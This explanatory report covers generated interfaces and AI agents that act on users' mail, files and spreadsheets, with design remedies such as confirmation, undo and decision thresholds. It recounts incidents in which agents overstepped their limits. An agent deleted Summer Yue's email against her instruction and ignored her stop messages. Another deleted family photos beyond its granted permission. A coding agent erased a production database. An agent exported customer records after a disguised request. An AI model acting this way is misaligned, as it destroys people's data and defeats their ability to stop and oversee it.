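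## Interfaces generated for each request

In the inboxes described so far, a model chose, ordered or rewrote messages, but people designed the screen that displayed them. A model can also create the screen itself, including the layout, the buttons and what the buttons do. The result is called a generated interface, or generative UI.

Suppose the owner of the inbox in the earlier example asks such a system, "What do I need to deal with this week?" It might produce a page with three cards, for the slides, the staff photo and lunch, and leave out the lease. In the earlier inbox, the user could still find the lease under "Other", but here the model also decides whether to include an "Other" section. If the user asks again on Wednesday, the model may produce a calendar instead of cards.

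Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues announced in *Generative UI* (2025) that Google had begun offering generated interfaces in its Gemini app and in AI Mode, the chat version of its search engine. By August 2026, they were available worldwide in English in AI Mode and were starting to appear in the AI summaries above ordinary search results, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Generated Interfaces Could Compete With Tool Pages*. In *5 new ways to level up your learning with Search*, Google gives the example of a search for "ph scale", which can now produce an interactive diagram. Google had not said which searches trigger a generated interface, so users could not tell beforehand whether they would get a working tool or a summary.

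### How a model makes a page

In a paper with the same main title, Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026) describe Google's method, partly through an early prototype:

1. The user types a request. The software adds instructions, about 3,000 words of them in the prototype, with the date and, if shared, the user's location.
2. The model works out what the user wants and plans an interactive page. It searches the web for facts, lists about a dozen possible features and drops the weak ones.
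3. It writes the whole page as code.
4. Small programs repair common faults. The paper lists nine, which do things like insert the keys that map services require and fix icons the model has made up.
5. The user's browser displays the page.

The prototype's instructions tell the model to build something interactive even for trivial requests. Someone who asks the time should get a clock application, perhaps with extra clocks for other cities. The instructions also forbid the page to store anything in the browser, so it can't return to the state the user left it in. None of the nine repair programs checks whether the facts are right or anything is missing. The model has to handle that itself, and it must base every factual claim on a search.

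*Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a planning stage. Before writing code, the model draws up state machines that specify how each part of the page should respond to a click. Rushby's method for finding automation surprises needs this kind of description, so an engineer could in principle apply the method to these state machines, provided the code follows the plan. A language model then writes scoring criteria for the request, and the system keeps revising its best attempt until a version scores 90 out of 100 or five rounds have passed.

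### What raters preferred

Leviathan and colleagues had two raters compare each pair of answers to the same request and choose the one they preferred or "neutral". One set of requests came from a website where people compare chatbots. For the other set, the researchers wrote requests for information.

| Generated page compared with | Chatbot requests: preferred generated page | Chatbot requests: preferred alternative | Information requests: preferred generated page | Information requests: preferred alternative |
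|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 97.0% | 3.0% | 95.5% | 3.5% |
| Text with headings and tables | 82.8% | 13.9% | 90.5% | 6.5% |
| Top Google result | 90.0% | 6.7% | 73.5% | 19.0% |
| Page by a human expert | 35.3% | 50.0% | 30.0% | 55.5% |

The experts were freelance web developers whom Google paid $100 to $130 a page for three to five hours' work. Google let them use AI tools but declined to answer questions about the requests. Raters still preferred the experts' pages more often than the generated ones, but on the chatbot requests the generated page did at least as well half the time. Generated pages took a minute or two to make, but raters saw only finished pages, so the results don't show whether people would still prefer a generated page after waiting for it.

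Chen and colleagues had 428 people compare generated interfaces with chat answers to 100 requests. Raters preferred the generated interface in 84% of comparisons with text from Claude 3.7 and 69% with text from GPT-4o. They also preferred it for "learnability", by 84% to 10% against Claude 3.7 and 55% to 35% against GPT-4o. But learnability here meant how easily a newcomer could start using the interface. People who rate a page once can't tell whether they would get faster with repeated use, and they may not get to reuse a page if each request generates a new one.

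### Stating the outcome

Jakob Nielsen, who has worked on usability since before the web existed, thinks people should no longer have to learn interfaces. In *Generative UI from Gemini 3 Pro*, he attributes the raters' preferences to the "navigation tax" of ordinary websites, where visitors work through menus and irrelevant material to reach one answer. Interfaces were expensive to build, so companies made them to last for years and serve millions of people, but a generated interface is cheap enough to use once and throw away.

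Smashing Magazine's *The Death Of The Button* makes the same case with a flight booking. On a travel site, the customer picks cities, dates and a cabin class, filters the results and scans dozens of flights. With what the article calls intent-driven design, they ask for a non-stop flight to Chicago next weekend, under $300 and arriving before five, and the software handles those steps for them.

This argument is strongest for tasks people do once. Someone preparing their home for an earthquake, one of the requests in Google's test, gains little from learning to navigate a website. Nielsen predicted that AI would design better interfaces than people by late 2026, but only for fairly simple problems like these. His prediction did not cover programs like Excel, which people use every day.

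Some evidence suggests that generated controls save effort. In *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), six people completed tasks with an AI agent in 1.2 rounds on average when the agent generated a form for them, and in 3.4 when it presented the same information as text. The comparison included only tasks whose forms worked in every session, so it leaves out any effort lost to broken forms. Stating a request in words is not always quicker than using a fixed interface. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a chatbot for industrial decisions was faster than a fixed dashboard on the easier task, but the advantage disappeared as tasks became more complex, and overall accuracy did not differ.

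Supporters of the idea concede part of the legibility problem. An article in Smashing Magazine points out that a customer who gets a strange result on an ordinary travel site can usually find the box they ticked by mistake, but that it is harder to find what went wrong when the software has interpreted a sentence. The article recommends that the program state its interpretation, such as "non-stop flights to Chicago under $300". Users could then spot a misread request, but not a suitable flight that the program had left out. Nielsen also writes in an article on the stages of AI products that users' mental models lag behind what the software can do.

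### Learning where things are

People learn where to look on a screen that stays the same. *The Keyhole Effect* (2026) cites a 2004 study by Cockburn that demonstrated this, and argues that chat prevents this learning because every new message moves the earlier ones. The menu experiments measured how much users' performance suffers when commands move. A page generated for each request could move everything, but applying those results to generated pages is still an inference.

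Pages may change less than expected when the request stays the same. *Vibe to Code* (2026) reran three of a designer's prompts three times each. The columns and sections generally stayed in place, but colours and typefaces often changed. Nine reruns is a very small sample, and people rarely repeat a request word for word.

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Maru*, studied what happens as requests build on one another. Twelve people planned picnics and explored careers or graduate programmes by asking for one generated page after another. In the basic version of the system, the model got a record of everything the user had done but didn't have to keep the structure of earlier pages. Participants approved of 71% of this version's pages in the first half of a session and 33% in the second.

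One participant asked the basic system to add activities to a calendar it had made, and it made a new calendar instead. Some people pasted in their old requests and added new conditions at the end. Others stopped asking for new pages and kept working in an old one, where nothing would move. The study measured approval, not how quickly people found things, and it used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Current models may be better at preserving what the user wants to keep.

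Few of these studies observed people for more than one session. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) followed three people through six or seven sessions over three to four days. Several of their preferences about how the software should consult them settled by the second session, but others were still changing in the fifth or seventh. These results are better evidence of how well software can learn a user's preferences than of how well users can learn the software.

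*Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab* (2026) reports that its researchers saw people fall back on familiar habits in their own studies of car assistants and design tools. For example, people typed a prompt when they could have sketched. The paper's explanation is that the systems responded too inconsistently for people to learn anything new. The researchers did not test this against a predictable system, and a few days of use don't show what happens over the months people normally take to master a program.

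### Screens that other people recognise

When colleagues use the same program, one can tell another that a command is near the bottom of the File menu. Support staff, trainers and manual writers rely on this shared layout too. If every screen is different, support staff can't tell whether a caller has overlooked the export button or the model never made one.

This claim rests mostly on argument, but the Maru study measured something close to it. When participants began the same task, their first pages had matching layouts only about half the time. By the end of the careers task, all six people using the basic system had a table, while the six using a version that stored their preferences for organising information had four different layouts among them. Participants approved of more of that version's pages, but a colleague would have found a user's screens harder to recognise.

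*Design Theater* (2026), a study of five tools that generate interfaces, raises the opposite worry, that these tools can present similar patterns as choices tailored to each user. It didn't measure human-made designs for comparison, so it can't show that the tools' pages resemble each other more than designers' pages do. Even if the tools' pages are more alike, a button in the same style can be in different places on two of them.

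A manual that directs readers to Page Setup is useless if the generated interface doesn't include it. A guide could teach people what to ask for, but small changes in wording can change a model's output. In *Generative UI as an Accessibility Bridge* (2026), participants preferred shopping pages that a model had rebuilt, once they knew a model had rebuilt them. Some asked how to get the original back and how to know what had changed. But fixed interfaces never suited everyone. Many pages work badly with the screen readers that blind people use, and a model can rebuild a page that its owner has not fixed.

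### Controls that show what is possible

A travel site's layover filter reminds people that they can choose the length of a layover, but a typed request includes only what they thought of. Findlater and McGrenere measured a related loss in menus that predict which commands people will use. More accurate predictions left people less aware of the commands they weren't using.

Generated pages may do better than a bare text box here. Google's model considers about a dozen features for each page, and one of Chen and colleagues' raters praised an interface for "anticipating what else may be needed". So a page may offer the layover filter to someone who never mentioned layovers. But if the filter is absent, the user can't tell whether the system can't filter by layover or the model left it out, whereas Office 2000 always kept Page Setup somewhere in the full menu.

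The user can ask for another version, but repeated revision doesn't reliably help. *Vibe Interventions* (2026), a controlled study of generated tools for changing habits, reports that it may make outcomes worse.

### Saving, fixing and restricting

The simplest remedy is to keep a page that works. In May 2026, Google's *Catch up on 12 major I/O 2026 moments* (2026) announced that Search would also build dashboards and trackers that people can return to. A saved page lets its owner learn where things are. It can also turn the model's judgment into a fixed rule. Suppose the model writes a tracker that lists every message containing "deadline". If the page doesn't call the model again, it will apply the same rule every day, and anyone who can read the code can see that it will miss a lease with the words "sign by Friday".

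Making a generated interface reusable takes effort. In *TaskArtisan* (2026), people analysed data either in a chat or with generated components they could reuse. Repeated steps took 4.3 minutes with the components and 7.8 in the chat, but the components took longer to set up, and total times did not differ significantly. The averages imply that the components added about seven minutes of setup and saved three and a half on the repeated steps, so people would have to do those steps twice to make up the extra setup time.

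Maru is designed to preserve the structure of pages while still letting them change. The full system turns what users do into written rules about how to group, nest and order items and what words mean, for example that "affordable" means under $1,800 a month. It then applies the relevant rules to each new page. Approval fell from 74% in the first half of a session to 61% in the second, a drop that could be due to chance, while approval of the basic system fell to 33%.

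The rules also caused trouble. When one participant moved from comparing the cost of living to looking for a research lab, the next three pages still had groupings for housing. By the last quarter of a session, more than 100 rules were active on average, and the two people with the most rules approved of the fewest pages. Users could read and edit every rule in a panel, but there were too many to keep in mind, and only 29 of the 838 rules that came from users were made or changed there. Users felt about as much in control as they did with the basic system.

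Companies can also restrict the model to a design system, which is an approved set of components with guidelines for using them. *GUIDE* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this doesn't guarantee consistent screens, because a model can combine approved parts in ways that don't fit the rest of the application. Designers also can't inspect every page in advance. Lee and colleagues therefore built a tool that learns from a designer's corrections to sample pages. In a blind test, 12 practitioners preferred the resulting pages to those from a model that had only examples and written guidelines. The test measured how well the pages matched the designers' intentions, and users might still find the pages unpredictable.

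A model can also adapt an application's existing screen to the task at hand. *Beyond Chat and Clicks* (2026) tested a system of this kind. People using it finished tasks in 182 seconds on average, compared with 242 seconds for people using a chat assistant. They got 100% of tasks right, compared with 91.7% for people using the chat assistant and 79.2% for an agent working alone.

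## Agents that change mail, files and spreadsheets

If a model ranks the lease message last or leaves it off a generated page, it is still in the mailbox. An agent, an AI system that uses software on a user's behalf over several steps, can also delete the message or reply to it. The user then has to catch a mistake before the agent acts, or be able to reverse it afterwards.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a journalist who asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs nearby. Operator bought a dozen on his card for about $31. An agent that could only report what it found would have given him a list, which he could have ignored.

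Mistakes also build up over several actions, whereas one misplaced message in a ranked list does not spoil the rest. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, quotes Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, who warns that a system with 95% accuracy per step becomes "chaotic" over 20 steps. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all 20 steps right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 99.5% accuracy per step, it is about 90%.

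A successful agent can save more work than a sorted inbox does. Goldman also describes a consultant, Bret Greenstein, whose agent emailed a dry cleaner, arranged a pickup, watched the doorbell camera and told him when the clothes had been collected. He could check this by seeing whether the clothes were gone.

### The deletion of Summer Yue's email

Summer Yue is a director of alignment at Meta, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on her Mac mini and took instructions by chat. The programmer Willison (2026) reproduced her posts of 23 February on his blog, with a description of her screenshot. They give this sequence:

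1. Yue had been using the agent on a small test inbox, and it had worked well.
2. She then asked it to check her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to."
3. The real inbox was too big for the model's context window, the amount of text it can work with at once. OpenClaw therefore compacted the session, which means that it replaced earlier text with a shorter summary. Yue said that her instruction was lost at this point.
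4. The agent began running commands to clear the inbox. A comment in one of them described a "nuclear option", which was to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on its keep list.
5. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she sent three messages telling it to stop, and it carried on.
6. She ran to the Mac mini. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she ended the deletion by killing all the processes there.

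Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said that weeks of success with the test inbox had made her overconfident. The test inbox was too small to reveal the problem. Suppose the context window holds 200,000 tokens and an average email takes 500. A test inbox of 50 messages would use 25,000 tokens, so the agent would never need to compact, however often the user repeated the test. A real inbox of 1,000 messages would fill the window after about 400 messages.

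Where a user types an instruction can determine how long it lasts. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that rules in the agent's memory file survive compaction, while rules in the chat may not. TechBriefly (2026) adds that other users have complained that compaction happens silently. Yue believed the agent was still waiting for her approval, much as a pilot with mode confusion believes the autothrottle is still controlling the speed.

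Compaction may not be the whole explanation. It can account for the missing prohibition, but something must also have led the agent to delete mail instead of suggesting what to delete. Yue had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in its files, and said she didn't yet know whether she had missed one. The news reports rely on her posts, so they don't establish the cause either.

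Readers quoted by Tom's Hardware said OpenClaw has a fixed rule for a plain "stop" message. Yue sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". If the readers are right, that rule could have ended the deletion, but only for a user who knew the exact wording.

Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, TechBriefly reports that it deleted more than 200 emails, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempted deletion. Wang and colleagues write that the emails were "irreversibly deleted", but the agent's own comment refers to the trash. Gmail users can restore messages from the trash for 30 days, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*. Yue could probably have recovered her mail unless the agent also emptied the trash.

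### A permission that did not match the action

The same month, the venture capitalist Nick Davidov reported that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, had deleted a folder of family photographs after he asked it to organise his wife's desktop. He had given it permission to remove temporary Office files, according to Particle.news' *VC Says Anthropic’s Claude Agent Deleted 15 Years of Family Photos*.

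The agent afterwards explained, in a message quoted by Futurism, that its script had run a delete command on what it thought was a separate empty folder. The command bypassed the Trash. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that the folder held more than 15,000 photos and that standard recovery tools failed. Apple's support staff helped Davidov restore the photos from iCloud Drive, which keeps deleted files for 30 days.

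Yue's instruction was no longer in the agent's context. Davidov's permission was still there, but he had approved a description, "temporary Office files", and the script acted on a folder that didn't match that description.

### What an ordinary delete command provides

Deleting mail or files by hand usually involves several steps that these agents skipped or weakened.

| Step | Deleting by hand | Yue's agent | Davidov's agent |
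|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | The user picks the items and sees which ones are selected | The agent chose messages by date and its own keep list | A script chose the folder |
| Confirmation | The program waits for a click | The agent deleted mail without the approval Yue had asked for | Davidov approved the removal of temporary Office files |
| Undo | The user restores items from the trash | Probably possible from Gmail's trash | The command bypassed the Trash, but iCloud had copies |

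The confirmation box is ordinary code that waits for a click every time, and the program then deletes exactly the items the user selected. Wang and colleagues point out that a prohibition typed into a prompt is only a request, which the agent weighs against other requests. After the deletion, Yue's agent added a rule to its memory file requiring it to show a plan and get approval before acting. That rule should survive compaction, but it works only if the model follows it.

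A designer could have kept all three steps. The agent could tick messages to delete, and Yue could untick any she wants to keep. The mail program, not the model, could then block deletion until she clicks, and delete only the messages still ticked. This safeguard would work even if the model lost her instruction. A simpler option is to give the agent permission to read mail but not change it, so it can only make suggestions.

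A confirmation box showing the folder's name and file count would have been hard for Davidov to mistake for a request to remove an empty folder. The software could also have moved all deleted files to the Trash and blocked commands that bypass it.

These steps would not catch every mistake. A user who sees a list of 200 messages may click "Delete" without reading it and miss the one line that mentions the lease. If the agent asked about each message separately, the user would lose most of the time the agent was supposed to save, so designers also need a threshold for when it should ask. Undo helps only if the user notices the loss in time. Davidov noticed within 30 days, but someone who opens their tax documents once a year probably won't notice a deleted one that soon.

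### Checking a spreadsheet agent step by step

A wrong number in a spreadsheet is harder to notice than a missing photo folder because it looks like any other number. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) studied whether people can supervise an agent better if it pauses as it works.

They began with eight people, who used an Excel add-in to work out a restocking order for a food warehouse. The add-in split the agent's work into steps, described each one, highlighted the cells it affected and let people correct it. Participants liked this but had five difficulties:

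- The descriptions often didn't explain why the agent had chosen one option over another, and people could not ask.
- The highlighting showed which values had changed but not the calculation behind them.
- Five people hesitated to correct a step because they could not predict how later steps would change.
- Three struggled to put their goals and constraints into instructions at the start.
- People were often unsure what to question, and all eight wanted a "second pair of eyes".

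Sabouri and colleagues then built a tool called PISTA. It pauses when the agent changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps. At each pause it shows an explanation, the formula, the cells the formula reads and the cells it fills. The user can ask a question or correct only that step. If the correction affects later steps, PISTA redoes them in a separate branch and keeps the original for comparison. Before the agent starts, PISTA also lists decisions the user may want to make, such as how to handle missing values.

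Showing the formula makes a large change much easier to check. If the agent fills 500 cells with a lookup formula, the user can read one formula instead of 500 results. The formula is a transparent rule, even though a model wrote it. A formula can still be wrong, for example if it adds up rows 2 to 400 in a sheet that runs to row 450. The total looks normal, but a user who knows the sheet's length can see from the formula that it leaves out 50 rows.

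In the evaluation, 16 people did one financial task with PISTA and another with a plain version of the agent, which made all its changes at once and then summarised them. Each task had five requirements.

| Average | With PISTA | With the plain agent |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements met | 53% | 50% |
| Problems noticed per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Words per request | 12.9 | 27.6 |
| Points covered when explaining the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |

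People also sent fewer requests with PISTA than with the plain agent. The paper gives PISTA's average as 3.18 in one place and 2.19 in another, and the plain agent's as 4.00.

PISTA clearly helped people understand what the agent had done. Their explanations covered significantly more of its steps and reasoning, and 12 of the 16 felt more ownership of the result. But the finished spreadsheets were hardly better, and with either version people left about half the requirements unmet. The difference in how many problems people noticed was small, and the count includes problems that the tool pointed out. Sabouri and colleagues conclude that people caught errors they would have missed in a finished spreadsheet, but the evidence for this is mainly what participants said.

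Understanding the steps may also have made some people check less. One participant trusted PISTA more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". Success rates were nearly equal, which gives little support for that extra trust. Only six of the 16 participants used the feature that showed formulas and cell ranges, where a mistake like the missing 50 rows would appear. Participants were mostly young and used language models often, and their tasks were short, so results might differ for other users or longer tasks.

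### One answer copied into many

A user who checks a step carefully may still not see how far its effects reach. *The Amplifier Effect* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) examines software that companies use to show that they comply with security laws and standards. Their requirements often overlap, so a company may have to answer much the same question several times. Two EU-funded platforms, CYBERFORT and CYBER-BRIDGE, save small companies this work by linking related questions. When a user answers one, the software copies the answer and its supporting document to all the others in the group. People create some of the links, and an AI service suggests more.

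In one of the paper's examples, a company answers "yes" when asked if its risk assessment covers known vulnerabilities, and attaches a security scan report. The software then writes "yes" under three other questions, including one about whether the company's products are on the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. If the scan covered only one of three product components, all four answers have the same flaw.

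Copying can also turn a correct answer into a false one. For example, a company might have a thorough risk assessment that lists a serious vulnerability it has not yet fixed. A "Yes" to the question about the assessment would be true, but it would become false if copied to the question about the products.

A single new link can connect many questions because the software joins whole groups. If question A is linked to B and B to C, an answer to A also reaches C. Suppose the user accepts an AI suggestion that links one question in a group of four to one in a group of six. The software then treats all ten as one group, which connects 24 previously unconnected pairs of questions, although the user has considered only one of those pairs.

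Kekatos and colleagues estimate the number of claims that depend on one answer as:

1 + *k* × (*F* − 1)

*F* is the number of laws and standards the company is working on, and *k* measures how densely questions are linked across them. With *F* = 4 and *k* = 3, one answer supports ten claims. This is described as an upper limit because the actual number depends on which links are in use.

A line under each question lists the other assessments the answer will be copied to, but the user does not review each copy. Kekatos and colleagues recommend asking the user to confirm when a copy would change an existing answer, or when it would use the answer to an optional question to fill in a mandatory one.

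Their evidence comes from inspecting the code of the two platforms, which they call their own tools, and rating the designs of 13 products, 11 of them from public information. They did not test users or count wrong answers, though they propose ways of measuring the problem. The paper therefore shows that one mistake can spread this way, but not how often it does. If somebody notices the mistake and corrects it, the correction should spread in the same way.

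### Where these failures fit

Wang and colleagues collected 695 incidents from two public databases and identified 12 kinds of failure between people and AI agents, several of which could occur in one incident. Their broad definition of agent includes chatbots. In 453 incidents, the user took part in each contribution the system made. In the other 242, the agent took the lead and the user only delegated the task, approved proposals or observed.

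They use Yue's case as an example of "intervention or handoff failure", in which a person recognises a problem but cannot regain control. The family photos are an example of "limited visibility", because Davidov could not see which files the agent was removing. The copied questionnaire answers are a design risk, not a reported incident, but they would fit "failure goes undetected", in which nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or other people.

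All 12 kinds occurred both with and without close user involvement. But in 54 of the 60 incidents where the failure was visible and the user had no real chance to stop it, the agent had been leading the work. In one of these, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds, too fast for a stop button to have helped much.

Wang and colleagues argue that what users can see, stop and undo depends on the agent's setup as well as the model. Yue's case supports this, since the same model could not have deleted anything if it had been given read-only access. A model that retained her instruction might also have avoided the problem, so better models can still help.

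Their counts do not show how common each failure is, because public databases contain only failures that people noticed and reported. Even the 152 incidents in the category for undetected failures are ones that somebody eventually detected. If an agent wrongly archived one lease renewal, the mistake would probably never appear in such a database.

### What a complete log can leave out

A log of everything an agent did might seem to solve this problem. Suppose the owner of the invented inbox tells an agent to deal with anything urgent, and it produces this log:

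| Time | Action |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Read six messages |
| 12:01 | Sent the manager the slides for Thursday |
| 12:02 | Sent head office a new staff photo |
| 12:03 | Finished |

The log accurately records every action the agent took. The lease is missing because the agent judged that it was not urgent and did nothing about it. To find that mistake, the user would have to compare the log with the inbox.

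The log could also record a judgment for each message, such as "Lease renewal: not urgent". A user with six messages would spot the error in seconds, but a user with 1,000 would have to read every judgment or search the ones marked "not urgent" for words like "sign" or "Friday".

Even that log would cover only the messages the agent looked at. One command in Yue's screenshot searched her inbox for at most 20 messages. A record of such a search shows the limit and the results, but not the messages the search didn't return.

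The compliance platforms have a similar problem because they add an audit trail entry for every answer the software writes, so one user decision can produce four entries. Those entries can correctly record four answers and four attached documents without showing that the scan missed two components. An auditor might even think the four answers independently support one another.

A log may also record an action too late for anyone to stop it. Wang and colleagues describe an agent at a financial firm that exported 45,000 customer records after someone disguised the request as routine administration. The system logged the export only after the data had left.

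### What agents record that people don't

Someone who deletes 200 emails by hand usually leaves less evidence than Yue's agent did, because the trash shows which messages they deleted but not how they chose them. The agent posted its commands in the chat as it worked, including the cutoff date and the exception for its keep list, so Yue could see that something was wrong while it was happening. Someone could also use the commands and the keep list to work out which messages the agent had meant to delete, and compare them with the trash.

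In Davidov's case, the agent's message identified the command that had deleted the photos. A person who had dragged the wrong folder to the Trash might not have remembered doing it. But the command is better evidence than the agent's explanation that it mistook the folder for an empty one, because a model's account of its own behavior can leave out what influenced that behavior.

PISTA records the steps behind a spreadsheet and the alternatives the user tried, while a person working by hand may leave only the final formulas. Kekatos and colleagues want compliance software to record who used the AI, what standing instructions it had, and a digital fingerprint of its output. Auditors could then compare answers people gave with and without AI help. Few people could describe work they did through menus in as much detail as these records would.

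Such records could also help investigators study failures. Wang and colleagues note that the public databases do not record how many actions an agent took between the last human input and the harm, but an investigator with a full log could count them.

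## Designs that keep the model's choices open to checking

An agent's log helps people check what it has already done. Designers have also proposed ways to make a model's choices easier to check before they take effect. Most of these take some of the user's time or make the model less flexible.

### Rules that a model writes and software applies

Suppose the owner of the example inbox tells the mail program, "Anything from my letting agent is important." The program could have a model turn this sentence into a filter once, then show the owner the filter and apply it with ordinary software. Or it could have the model interpret the sentence again for each new message.

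The filter might be "put mail in the main list if the sender's address contains 'harbourlettings'". This rule is transparent even though a model wrote it. The user can predict where a message will go and check the filter afterwards. They can also see what it will miss, such as a rent reminder that the agency sends through a payment company. A model that read the reminder would probably connect it with the flat, but it might also exclude some of the agency's messages as not what the user meant, and the user wouldn't know.

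The user can also test a filter on old mail. If the program lists every message from the past year that the filter would have moved, the user can check whether last year's lease renewal is among them. The filter will treat the same message the same way next year, but a model may not.

Kagi Mail, an email service in public beta, lets people write rules as sentences, which is much easier than building a filter. Kagi's examples include "Receipts go in Receipts" and "Anything from my kid's school is important", and users can turn off any rule, including the built-in ones. Kagi doesn't say on its product page whether a sentence becomes a fixed filter or a model interprets it for each message. The difference would matter if the school hired a new company to run its trips. A fixed filter based on the school's address would miss the company's emails until somebody changed it, while a model might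 or might not count them as coming from the school.

### An experiment with labels, rules and prompts

*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways for people to tell software what to hide. The 37 participants had no programming experience, and most were undergraduates at two US universities. The researchers asked them to imagine running a YouTube channel whose videos on gun control had attracted many comments.

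Each participant first marked 100 real comments "keep" or "remove", which gave the researchers a personal answer key. Participants then spent 15 minutes building a filter with each of three systems, in random order:

- With labels, they marked more comments as examples, and a model learned from them.
- With rules, they listed words and phrases to remove, and could add exceptions. A language model suggested similar phrases, but ordinary software applied the rules.
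- With prompts, they described what they wanted removed, and a 2023 version of GPT-4 judged each comment.

The three systems did not differ significantly in accuracy, but prompts caught more unwanted comments. Their recall was 23 percentage points higher than that of rules and about 21 points higher than that of labels. Participants wanted to remove 35 of the 100 comments on average, so prompts caught roughly eight more than rules did. Since accuracy was almost the same, prompts must also have removed roughly eight more comments that participants wanted to keep. That may be a good trade for someone filtering abuse, but in an inbox it would mean losing eight more messages the user wanted to see.

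Prompts were also quicker to set up. They reached 95% of their best score on a measure that combines precision and recall in about five minutes. The recall of rules kept rising for the full 15 minutes but stayed below that of prompts. The experiment doesn't show whether it would have caught up over weeks of small corrections, which is how people usually adjust their mail filters.

Participants understood the rule system's mistakes best because it showed them which phrase had triggered a removal. They could not always fix the problem, though, since the same phrase might also appear in harmless comments. Prompts produced stranger errors. One participant could not work out why their filter had removed "Jessica is the best". Another pasted in a comment as an example of what to remove, and the filter still kept it. Some people responded by writing prompts that resembled rules and listed insults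 to look for.

No system was a clear favourite. Participants found rules easiest for specific topics, such as news of a particular bombing, and prompts easiest for broad categories they could describe. Labels suited people who could recognise an unwanted comment but could not explain why it was unwanted.

The rule system is only a partial test of model-written rules. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues stopped participants from asking the language model to list every offensive word, to keep rules and prompts separate. A model that wrote the whole list might narrow the gap in recall, since participants struggled to think of enough words, but a list of 1,000 words is hard to check. Current models would probably also interpret prompts better than the one in this experiment.

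A mail program could let a fixed rule sort messages and use a model only to flag those the model would have put elsewhere. If the two disagreed about five messages in 100, the user could read those five and decide whether to change the rule. The program would not flag messages that the rule and the model both put in the same wrong place.

### When to act, ask or do nothing

People can't write a rule for every case, so a model will have to judge some itself. A designer can still decide how sure the model must be before it acts, and *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) sets out a way to do this. Horvitz cited the debate between Shneiderman and Maes and wanted to combine direct manipulation with agents instead of choosing between them.

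His example was LookOut, a program that worked with Microsoft Outlook. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It could then open the calendar and fill in the details, ask the user first, or do nothing.

Let *p* be the probability that the user has the goal, and let *u* be the value of each outcome to the user, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The program should act if:

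*p* × *u*(act, goal) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, no goal) > *p* × *u*(not act, goal) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(not act, no goal)

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to archive a message, and the goal is that the user wants it archived. These values are invented:

- If the agent does what the user wants, whether that means archiving the message or leaving it, the value is 1.
- If it leaves a message the user wanted archived, the value is 0.9, because the user has to archive it by hand.
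- If it archives a message the user wanted to keep, and the user notices and restores it, the value is 0.8.

At *p* = 80%, archiving the message is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and leaving it is worth 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.92, so the agent should archive it. The two options are equal at *p* = 67%, which is the threshold for acting. The formula for the adaptive toolbar gives the same threshold, 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1) ≈ 67%.

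If the user never notices the mistake, the value of wrongly archiving a message falls to 0. At *p* = 80%, archiving is then worth only 0.80, so the agent should leave the message alone. The threshold for archiving rises to 91%.

Horvitz added a third option, asking the user, which interrupts them but avoids most of the harm from a wrong guess. If asking is worth 0.95 whatever the answer, one threshold separates doing nothing from asking, and another separates asking from acting.

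| Share of wrongly archived messages the user notices | Average value of a wrong archive | Act above, if the agent can't ask | Ask between | Act above, if the agent can ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.8 | 67% | 50% and 75% | 75% |
| Half | 0.4 | 86% | 50% and 92% | 92% |
| None | 0 | 91% | 50% and 95% | 95% |

In this example, an unnoticed mistake is only ten times as bad as having to archive a message by hand. If the mistake meant losing a flat, the threshold would be much closer to 100%.

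These figures give designers a practical reason to make mistakes visible. Suppose a weekly list of archived messages helped the user notice all of those archived by mistake instead of half. The agent could then archive messages without asking when it was 75% sure instead of 92%. The user would have fewer questions to answer, but would spend some of the time saved reading the list.

Unnoticed mistakes also inflate the model's estimate of *p* if it learns from corrections. Suppose the agent has archived 100 similar messages, ten of them wrongly, and the user has noticed and restored five. The corrections imply that the agent was right 95% of the time, but the true figure is 90%. According to the table, an agent whose user notices half its mistakes should ask when *p* is 90%. This one would act without asking because its estimate is 95%.

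LookOut avoided much of this problem because it worked on messages the user was already reading. If it failed to offer the calendar, someone who wanted to arrange a meeting would notice and could click an icon to start LookOut. Users could also run it manually and hover over the icon to see what it would have done. When LookOut could not identify a day, it showed a whole week instead of guessing, which left the user less to undo.

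LookOut's users could set the values of the outcomes or the two thresholds themselves. A setting such as "ask me unless you are 92% sure" is easy to state, but users can't check the probability the model compares with it, so they can't predict what will happen to a particular message. The setting's main benefit is that the questions let users catch mistakes before the system acts, provided the model's probabilities are lower when it is more likely to be wrong.

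### Six requirements for agent interfaces

Designers can leave out useful controls to save money or because a simpler screen sells better. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) propose that regulators require some of these controls. They point out that the law already regulates parts of other interfaces, such as the unsubscribe button in marketing emails. The EU also requires large platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling.

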